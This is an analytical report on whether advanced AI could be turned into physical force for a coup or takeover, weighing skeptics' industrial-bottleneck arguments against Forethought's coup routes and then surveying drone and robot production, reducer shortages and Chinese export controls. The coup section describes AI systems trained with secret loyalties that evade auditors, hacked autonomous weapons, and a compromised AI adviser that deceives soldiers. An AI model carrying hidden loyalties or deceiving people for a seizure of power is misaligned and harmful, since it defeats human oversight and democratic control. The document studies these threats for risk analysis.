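# Physical and industrial limits on turning AI capability into coercive force

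## Why would software superiority not be enough to take control?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two kinds of takeover. In one, an AI system pursues its own goals and people lose the ability to stop it. In the other, people stay in charge of the AI and use it against everyone else. This second kind might need only one person or a few people who command advanced AI, such as a company head, a head of state or some senior officers. They would use systems far better than anyone else's to take control of a country.

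A common doubt is whether software alone can provide the physical means to take control. Software can write plans, persuade people and break into computers, but governments ultimately rely on coercive force, the means to make people obey by violence or the threat of it. That force consists of soldiers, police officers, vehicles and weapons in particular places. A group with brilliant software but none of these would have nobody to carry out the software's plans.

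Spelled out, the doubt is a chain of five premises:

1. To control a country, a group needs force that is physically present there.
2. A group that cannot count on soldiers needs machines instead, and machines need factories, parts, energy and supply lines.
3. Building all this takes years.
4. Other people can see it happening.
5. So the government, or a rival, has time to stop the attempt before the force is large enough to win.

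The last step is partly an inference and partly a new claim. A government that sees a build-up still has to understand it and be willing to act. The length of the build-up matters only relative to how long the state takes to respond. A build-up that takes six months fails if the state can respond in one, and even a five-year build-up succeeds if nobody acts in that time.

### The case against a takeover by machines

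Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has argued along these lines since 2014, beginning with an essay for Vox that Electronic Design summarized in *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). Lee wrote that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. He allowed that robots might one day look after other robots, but he saw an infinite regress, because robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be enormously complex and would need still more robots to service them. The regress need not be infinite, since robots could repair each other much as doctors treat other doctors, but such a closed loop would still have to contain many different skills and parts. Lee also thought that power comes from relationships more than from intelligence, and that any plausible plan for taking over the world would need thousands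 of people to cooperate.

Lee took the physical argument further in a reply to readers of Understanding AI. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, had suggested that a large population of AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilization. Lee replied that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers would still have to build a factory. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, so local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The AI would also have to recruit skilled workers, who would figure out what they were making, and some of them would report it. A remote island has no neighbours, but it would need ports and airports before it could have a factory, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops around the world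 could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concluded that governments would notice and stop any such effort long before it became a global threat.

In this example, Lee asks what it would take to beat the world's armies, which is a very high bar. A group that wants to hold one capital city for one week may need much less.

In another exchange on Understanding AI, Lee used the example of a new rocket to discuss whether more intelligence could shorten the wait. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design one quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader suggested that simulation could replace the tests. Lee answered that every simulation rests on simplifying assumptions that only a physical test can check, and that a supplier's part may not match its specification. The reader replied that engineers build skyscrapers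 to new designs without first watching prototypes collapse. The objection is fair, but skyscrapers are a mature technology with a long record of data. The example therefore supports skipping physical tests more for a group that copies existing weapons than for one that hopes to win with new ones.

Other critics make an economic argument. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted computing clusters drawing 100 gigawatts by 2030 (a typical power plant delivers about one) and robot factories that build more robot factories. It argues that nobody can ramp up one high-end product without also ramping up every component that goes into it, which means changing the whole economy, including the approvals, transport and human work that slow it down. On this view, a robot workforce will take decades at best. As evidence,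 the essay cites the physics laboratory CERN, where planning the next collider took $20 million and several years, though this is weak evidence of how fast a builder in a hurry could move. Epoch AI's more recent *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a similar objection to forecasts of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years of automated AI research.

### What carries over to human plotters

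Lee wrote mainly about an AI acting against humanity, but most of the engineering constraints apply equally to people. A chief executive who wants a robot army needs the same permits, parts and tests as a rogue AI, and has to wait just as long for concrete to set.

The social half of the argument applies poorly to a human leader who uses AI to take control. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that an AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot talk to anybody face to face, which puts it at a great disadvantage in recruiting helpers. A company head has friends, lawyers and a payroll, and can meet local officials in person. A president can sign procurement orders, and a general can tell people what to do.

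Human plotters also need fewer robots than an AI would to keep a country running. *understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays an argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that no AI takeover can last until AI systems are self-sufficient, since an AI that harms the people who maintain its hardware undermines its own survival. Estimates of how soon that could happen vary (in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee give answers that range from within ten years to a median of fifty). But people who seize a country usually want it in working order and still inhabited, so the staff of the power stations can go on running them, as they do under most dictators. Those staff can also refuse, strike or inform on their rulers, so Lee's older point that plotters need thousands of people to cooperate still applies.

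Lee also argued that no single AI would gain much power if everybody had a superhuman assistant. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he pointed out that a human chess player loses to the best software but has a much fairer fight with software of her own. He expected companies to keep selling access widely, because the world has far more computing power than one copy of a model can use, and a company has to run many copies to get full value from its model. A company does need many copies for that, but they can all work for the same person. Whether rivals and defenders have comparable AI therefore depends on company policy and law.

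Lee told a reader of Understanding AI that trouble is entirely plausible if people put AI in charge of everything, and that the right response is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. His reassurance therefore depends on humans keeping control of the world's existing weapons.

### Four routes through military AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens if that condition fails. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It assumes AI systems much better than those of 2025, which can beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers.

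The paper argues that even dictators depend on other people, and that AI could remove this dependence. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can stall, which spreads power more widely. AI could change this in three ways. Institutions might replace their staff with systems loyal to one leader, developers might build systems with a secret loyalty, or a few people might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. The paper considers the third likely because companies already run models internally for months before releasing them, and would probably never release the most dangerous skills to the public. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, provided each copy used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. Those copies could do only mental work until they had machines to control.

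The authors then describe four routes by which someone could use military AI to stage a coup.

The simplest way to gain control of military robots is through a flawed command structure. Suppose an army buys autonomous robots under pressure from a foreign rival, and its suppliers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some of those cases, the robots will follow an illegal order. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he or she has a respectable reason to ask for this design.

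Secret loyalties work more slowly. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would eventually be installed in military equipment after passing every test. Outside auditors may miss the loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the company's.

In the hacking route, someone with a large lead in cyber capability breaks into many autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and seizing others. If one company's AI designed most of the weapons in a rush, they may share the same few flaws, so the attacker might not need to find a separate way into each one.

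The remaining route is a rapid, secret build-up, in which the group makes a force of its own.

Until the state has put autonomous forces into service, the only route open to plotters is to build up their own. A flawed command structure, a secret loyalty or a hack helps them only if there are already machines to command. The automation does not have to be complete, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Once such machines exist, the physical bottleneck offers much less protection. The state has openly bought the factories and spent years producing the machines for national defence, so nobody has used that time to stop a coup, and the plotters take over the finished forces.

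Forethought agrees with skeptics that building military force today is "inherently slow and visible", and that a state would discover and shut down any private army long before it became strong enough to matter. But it thinks advanced AI could change this by compressing more than a decade of military research into months, and later by doing the factory work too, which would leave no human workers to expose the build-up. The second change depends on having robots that can do factory work.

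Their own illustration follows the skeptics' order of events surprisingly closely. A company automates its research, raises trillions of dollars, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. The industry comes first and is visible to everyone, and only the decision to make weapons is sudden. So the dispute is partly about whether a government would treat a very large and apparently peaceful robot industry as a warning.

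The paper also describes coups that need no military robots. In one scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Human soldiers supply the force, or at least stay in their barracks.

### What is the group trying to do, and who is in it?

A coup is an illegal seizure of the top of a state by people inside or close to it, usually within hours or days. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The plotters need enough force in a few places for a short time, and they need everyone else to believe resistance is pointless. An occupation means holding territory and enforcing rule on its population over months or years. That takes force in many places every day, along with repair and replacement, so the chain of premises constrains an occupation much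 more than a coup.

A new ruler inherits a working state if officials and police accept him, but has to occupy his own country if they refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that a ruler could respond to strikes by replacing the strikers with AI. Software might be enough to replace clerks and analysts, but replacing dockers and line repairers would require robots, which depend on factories and parts.

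The bottleneck also depends on who is trying to take control. A company head may have money, computing power and engineers, but he has no army. He must either make or buy his own armed machines (a self-built force) or infiltrate the state's forces through a hidden loyalty or a hack. Every premise in the chain applies to the first route, while the second requires him to wait for the armed forces to automate, on a schedule he does not set.

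A head of state already commands soldiers, bases and a defence budget, but the soldiers may refuse an illegal order. Autonomous weapons attract him because they might carry it out. He can buy these weapons openly, or misuse procurement to build a personal guard. Senior officers have units of their own, but colleagues who command other units may fight back.

The skeptical argument therefore applies most strongly to a company head who wants to build an army and hold a country with it, and very little to a president who wants to stage a coup with an army that is already full of robots.

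The main replies to the skeptics dispute different premises. Those who expect machines to build machines dispute the claim that building takes years. They include Davidson and Hadshar in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* imagines car factories converted to make robots and a robot economy within months. People who point to cheap drones deny that useful force needs so much industry. Automated factories would weaken the premise that others can see the build-up, because there would be no workers who could reveal it. If a group can take over the state's own forces, it does not have to build anything. And if threats alone can make people obey, force may not need to be present across the country.

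## How fast have states raised weapons and drone production?

The skeptics' third premise is that building a robot force takes years. Nobody has built a large one yet, so the best evidence comes from countries that needed many weapons quickly. Some increased their output several-fold in a single year, but the yearly totals often leave out a slow start.

Denain and Rivière (2026) collected several such cases for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which examines how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers would run the factories, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots.

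Their starting point is what factories made in 2025. The doubling time is how long it takes for yearly output to double.

| Type of machine | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids (two legs and two arms) | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four legs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

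Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoid numbers are growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security. The cheapest Chinese models cost about $1,600. Still, the world made fewer than 100,000 legged robots in 2025, so a group that wanted 50,000 would have had to buy about half of them.

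### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière then compared how fast production grew before and after a war suddenly raised demand. In the table below, a multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column shows growth after the shock divided by growth before it. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and they often carry an explosive.

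| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

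They conclude that demand shocks make production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster in the most comparable cases. These multiples compare growth after the shock with growth before it, so they are not annual increases in output. American tank output rose almost 4.5-fold a year, but the case counts as only 1.7 because tank production was already growing quickly before the shock.

The same shock shortens the doubling time much more in a slow-growing industry than in a fast-growing one. Drone output doubles every 33 months, which is growth of about 1.29 times a year. A shock that multiplies this by 1.4 to 2.2 raises it to 1.8 to 2.8 times a year, which cuts the doubling time to roughly 8 to 14 months. Quadruped output grows about 2.3 times a year, so the same shock cuts its doubling time from 10 months to between 5 and 7. Denain and Rivière give slightly longer times of 10 to 16 months for drones and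 other mature types, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

Two of the six cases fall outside the range. Drones are below it, in large part because of how they are counted. Synthetic rubber is far above it, because the industry had barely existed before and almost any new factory would have produced very high growth. Even with massive government funding, the United States took four years to build that industry.

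That leaves four cases, three of them from the same war. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether these cases overestimate or underestimate how fast robot production could grow. A machine that could replace manual workers might attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The range is a sensible first guess at how fast a country can raise production in an emergency, but it is a poor guide to the fastest growth physically possible.

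### American aircraft and the slow start at Willow Run

The American aircraft boom began well before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Britain and France started placing large orders with American manufacturers in 1938 and paid for some of the new factory space. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for an industry that could make 50,000 planes a year.

Historians usually put American output at roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output tripled in the year before the country was fully at war, and by 1944 it was growing only about 12 percent a year. Measuring from Pearl Harbor shows a fivefold rise in three years but leaves out the three preceding years of orders.

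Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan went through much of this delay by itself. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 and needed about six months and $47 million to get the plant ready to start training workers, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. With 3.5 million square feet of floor space, it was one of the largest factories in the world.

Ford wanted to build the four-engined B-24 bomber the way it built cars. Its head of production, Charles Sorensen, divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 smaller ones. Established aircraft makers thought the production rate he promised was preposterous, and for a long time they seemed to be right. Business Insider reports that the first Ford bomber took off on 15 May 1942, after numerous delays, but Airplanes Online dates the first completed plane to 1 October. Ford probably built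 the May aircraft before the assembly line was working properly.

The government's repeated changes to the bomber's design caused the most trouble. Ford's methods depended on making the same thing repeatedly, so every modification required a slow and expensive change to the line, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford, a Michigan museum. The company also had to train riveters and other new workers in classrooms at the plant. The problems continued into 1943, when critics were calling the factory "Will it Run", according to the same account.

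Ford's Willow Run plant eventually turned out one B-24 bomber every 63 minutes, and built 8,685 before it closed in 1945, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Liberator Assembly Line at Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. But it didn't reach that pace until 1944, about three years after construction began, even though Ford was one of the world's most experienced mass producers and another company had already designed the aircraft.

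Advanced AI could probably have shortened those three years by planning the assembly line better, working out the consequences of each design change sooner and teaching the riveters. The federal government also had to build a freeway to carry workers and materials to the plant and spend $20 million on a new community to house people, which AI would have had a harder time speeding up.

### Ukraine's drones, and Russia's

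Ukraine's drone industry grew much faster. *Ukraine Now Set to Produce 4 Million Drones Annually*, Kabachynskyi's article for a government-run outlet, cites a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology cluster. The study estimates that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and 300,000 in 2023. The numbers are uncertain, and Georgetown Security Studies Review puts the 2023 total at 600,000.

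*Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Warsaw think tank OSW, puts Ukraine's 2024 output at about 2.2 million drones of all types. StateWatch counts only 1.7 million, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2025), but it leaves out drones that charities, city councils and military units ordered for themselves. OSW expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, and in November of that year Army Recognition (2025) cited a Bloomberg estimate of about 4 million a year. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed a rate of 10 million a year and hoped to double it, according to The Straits Times' *EU chief announces 'drone deal' with Ukraine*.

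If these figures are roughly right, output grew 60 to 100 times in the first year and about seven times in the second (or less than four times, if Georgetown's number for 2023 is correct). Since then it has about doubled each year. Kabachynskyi's claim of thousandfold growth is true but mostly reflects how few drones Ukraine made in 2022. Doubling every year is still very fast, and is probably more useful for predicting what an industry can do once it is large.

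Claims about 2026 need care because officials often quote capacity, meaning what factories could make if someone bought everything. Kabachynskyi reported a capacity of up to 4 million drones for 2024, almost twice what OSW says Ukraine actually made. According to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said early in 2026 that more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPV drones a year. Just Security puts actual FPV output in 2025 at about 3 million.

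The latest figure, 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, comes from Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Firsov adds that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones on top of these. That contradicts Zelensky's total of 10 million, so Ukraine's output this year is uncertain by several million drones.

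Purchases can also be mistaken for output. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports a ministry statement about its own purchases, although the headline refers to production. The ministry's orders came to 5.5 times the number placed over the same months of 2025, and deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times. For FPV drones, the contracts signed so far in 2026 were 54 percent above the total for all of 2025, according to UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). One agency's purchases can rise much faster than national output, for instance if it starts paying for drones that volunteers used to buy.

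Russia is aiming for similar numbers of small drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited a Russian plan for 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. The figure is a target rather than a count of drones built, and it comes from Russia's enemy.

Russia's production of one-way attack drones, which fly long distances and destroy themselves on their targets, seems to have grown only slightly between March and August 2026. The main type is the Geran, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia made about 5,500 a month in March and about 5,800 in August, a rise of about 5 percent, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026). Over the same period Russia seems to have moved some of its production from propeller-driven Gerans to faster jet-powered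 ones, so part of its effort went into making better drones instead of more of them.

According to an October estimate in BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі*, Russia can make over 6,500 drones a month in the Alabuga industrial zone. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Russia's drone order for 2026 exceeds 100,000, or more than 8,000 a month, although the order may include kinds of drone that the Alabuga estimate doesn't count.

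Expanding Geran drone production much further will take Russia years, even though it is a large state that has been at war for more than four years. According to UNIAN's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says Russia plans to add enough carbon-fibre capacity by 2029 for another 28,000 Gerans a year, a 78 percent increase. Those numbers imply that Russia now makes about 36,000 a year, about half of what the Ukrainian estimate for August implies, so analysts evidently disagree about current output.

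### Why the worldwide figure looks so slow

Epoch AI's table has world FPV production growing by a factor of only 1.32 a year because of the war, while Ukraine's own output grew many times over. The row probably covers drones of every kind, despite its label. Denain and Rivière's trend for all drones works out to a factor of 1.29 a year, very close to the table's figure. In the same report, they describe Ukraine's FPV makers going from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year. Output that started at a few thousand could not have reached that level by growing by a factor of 1.32 a year.

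The world already made a lot of drones before Ukraine did. Extrapolating Epoch's trend back from 16 million drones in 2025 gives about 7.5 million in 2022, when Ukraine made a few thousand, less than 0.1% of the total. By 2025, Ukraine's 4.5 million would have been more than a quarter of the world total and over half of the growth since 2022. World production can rise slowly despite a boom in one country if production elsewhere hardly grows.

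Ukraine's record is a better guide than the world's to what one determined buyer can do. But Ukraine raised production this fast partly because it could buy motors, cameras and batteries from China's huge existing industry. A buyer who wanted a million humanoid robots would have a much smaller industry to draw on.

### The wait before the new factories open

Growth rates are a poor guide to how long it takes to produce the first extra machine. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 if cost doesn't matter. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and they consider it one of the better comparisons because assembling cars is fairly similar to assembling humanoid robots.

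Converting an existing car plant can save a lot of time in the West. A full refit of an American assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months, and Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. These times give some support to forecasts like Daniel Kokotajlo's, in which car factories switch to making robots. Willow Run supports such forecasts less than it might seem to, because the car company that ran it had to put up a new building first.

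In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd roughly estimates how many robots the world's car factories could make if they switched to producing them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kg each, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. If the factories could turn half of that car weight into robots, they would make roughly 840 million a year. The estimate is a good reason to think that metal and floor space won't run out, but it doesn't establish much more, because 80 kg of car has far fewer precise joints than an 80 kg robot.

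The wait for new factories can matter more than how fast output grows once they open. Suppose factories make 80,000 quadruped robots a year, about the 2025 figure, and output doubles every six months after new factories open. For simplicity, assume output stays flat until then. The table shows the annual production rate at the end of each year.

| Wait before new factories open | After one year | After two years | After three years |
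|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320,000 | 1,280,000 | 5,120,000 |
| 9 months (China) | 113,000 | 453,000 | 1,810,000 |
| 24 months (most of the West) | 80,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |

After three years, the Western factories produce one-sixteenth as much as they would have without the two-year wait. In general, a wait of length *L* divides later output by 2^(*L*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time. A delay therefore reduces later output by a larger factor when growth is faster. If output doubled only once a year, the same wait would divide it by four.

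Assuming flat output is too pessimistic, because some new factories are always under construction. If quadruped output kept doubling every ten months during the two-year wait, it would reach about 1.7 million a year by the end of the third year. The top row's figure of 5 million a year is too optimistic, because existing suppliers of precision gearboxes could support only about 750,000 quadrupeds a year.

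Denain and Rivière run into the same problem with humanoid robots. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year. Extrapolating from historical growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. But manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, so Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

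Small drones mostly avoid this delay because people can assemble them in workshops. Ukraine went from a few thousand drones to hundreds of thousands in about a year, and a group plotting a coup might want far fewer than that. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits. The premise that building takes years is therefore much stronger for legged robots than for small drones.

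### Who gave the orders and paid for them

The United States and Ukraine both expanded production openly, with the state as the main customer. The US government promised to buy the aircraft and paid for much of the new plant. In early 1942 it also stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed the car companies' workers and machines for war production.

OSW reports that Ukraine's government set aside a record 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) for domestically made drones in 2025 and added another 216 billion that summer. In 2024 the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones, nearly three-quarters of that year's output. The European Union is now also lending money for drone production, starting with €6 billion. Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said in a ministry statement quoted by UA.NEWS that predictable contracts let manufacturers plan production and order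 parts in advance.

Ukraine's early drone makers are a partial exception. At the start of the full-scale war, the army's drone units were badly short of money. According to OSW, volunteers raised funds for them and people assembled drones in makeshift home workshops. So private citizens can start a weapons industry without waiting for the state. But these Ukrainians were arming their own country's soldiers against an invader, with public support and no reason to fear the police. Their workshops also left the army with over 250 models of very uneven quality, and most of the growth in production came later, when the state was buying on a huge scale.

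A private group planning to seize power could not ask for donations or sign public weapons contracts. A rich company could build robot factories openly as a business, much as Tesla built its plant in Shanghai, and could pay suppliers to put its orders first. It could not order other carmakers to stop making cars, but a head of state might do so in the name of national defence.

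## Which parts limit how many robots and drones can be made?

Precision gearboxes are currently the scarcest part in humanoid robots, so their supply limits how many can be made. Small drones don't need these gearboxes, but the motors in both humanoids and drones contain magnets that come almost entirely from China.

### What goes into a humanoid and a small drone

A humanoid has an electric motor at each major joint. Magnets inside the motor push against a changing magnetic field, which makes the shaft spin. The shaft spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, so a gearbox called a reducer trades some of that speed for more torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and torque sensors measure its turning force. Cameras and motion sensors help the robot see and balance, chips process the readings, and a battery supplies power.

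A typical small drone has four motors, four propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few cheap chips that keep it level. Propellers are light and need speed more than torque, so they can sit on the motor shafts without a reducer.

Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each part with the amount a robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Battery makers produce about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would use about 0.1 percent of that.

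The table shows how many robots the supply of each scarcer part could support. The screws turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. A dash means Denain and Rivière give no figure.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
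| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Each figure assumes that one type of robot gets the whole world supply of a part. Other industries buy these parts too, so the real ceilings are lower. But manufacturers publish little about their output, and Denain and Rivière think their own supply estimates are probably too low for every part listed below the reducers in the table.

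For drones, they expect propellers and possibly chips to run short, but only at far higher volumes. Propellers are also much easier to make than reducers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Steckler (2026), describes two markets for the chips. The United States and its allies dominate the market for advanced chips such as Nvidia's Jetson, which can run AI on board a drone. But drones use more of the simpler chips that handle flight control and communications, and China is on track to control that market.

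### Why reducers limit humanoids most

A humanoid usually contains 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers fit into tight spaces such as wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière base their ceiling on a fairly simple humanoid with six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 of these humanoids, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for the same number.

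That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Quadrupeds use planetary reducers too, so the world could not reach both ceilings in the same year.

Robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers, so fewer could be made. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that designs like this could require at least three times as many reducers per robot. Their ceilings imply that the simple humanoid has 22 reducers, so tripling would add 44. If all 44 added reducers were strain wave reducers, the world's annual supply of 12 million would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. Warehouse work may not need such hands, though, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

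Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers to grow because they are much easier to make than chips. Manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Japanese companies have long led the market, but Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting lower margins. They are also close to their suppliers and customers, which helps them improve their designs faster. Output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. If demand suddenly jumped, Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Even then, they expect shortages to ease little in the first year.

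The ceiling matters much more to a country that wants millions of humanoids than to a small group that wants 50,000. The group would need 300,000 planetary reducers, a tenth of the world's yearly output. It might have to outbid other buyers and wait, but manufacturers already make enough to fill the order.

### How much comes from China

China also makes most of the finished robots. Chinese companies had nearly 90 percent of the humanoid market in 2025. Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoids, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. These figures come from Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on military hardware at Airbus, and were reported by Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. Unitree also has about 40 percent of the quadruped market, according to Denain and Rivière. Steckler puts China's share of the world drone market at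 over 80 percent.

Magnets are the most concentrated part of the supply chain. The strongest common type contains neodymium, one of 17 metals called rare earths, and often some dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. According to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply, China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91 percent. It also made 94 percent of sintered magnets, which are pressed and baked from powder, up from about half in 2005. Urbanski puts China's share at 90 to 98 percent for the magnets in drone motors and robot actuators.

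The IEA estimates that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025 and could fall to 70 percent by 2035, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Other countries will find it harder to replace China's magnets than its refining. The IEA expects existing magnet factories outside China to meet well under 20 percent of demand outside China in 2035, even with their planned expansions. Some magnet-making equipment has very few suppliers outside China and can take several years to arrive.

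Batteries are less scarce, but China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells. It also produces over 90 percent of processed graphite, which most of those cells need, according to Hiru News.

### Export controls since 2023

In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. It added controls on some drones and drone parts in September and on some graphite in December. The restrictions are now much broader, although several are on hold while China negotiates with the United States. The table shows their status at the start of December 2026, based on Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

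| Restriction | Introduced | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, some battery materials, and foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

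The April 2025 licence requirement also covered magnets that contain the seven elements. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers had to cut production or temporarily close factories, according to the IEA. China then granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months. China exported 57,392 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, only 1.3 percent less than in 2024, according to customs data reported by S&P Global.

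China can also aim controls at particular countries and companies. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exporting goods with military uses to Japan, one of the few other countries that make rare-earth magnets. In June it put ten American companies on its export control list, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. They included MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth. Both are central to American efforts to depend less on China, as Gupta (2026) notes for S&P Global.

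### What happened when Skydio lost its batteries

The American company Skydio makes drones in California. In October 2024 China sanctioned it for selling drones to Taiwan, where its only customer was the fire service. Chinese officials visited Skydio's suppliers and ordered its only battery supplier, Dongguan Poweramp, to stop deliveries, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Kyiv Post.

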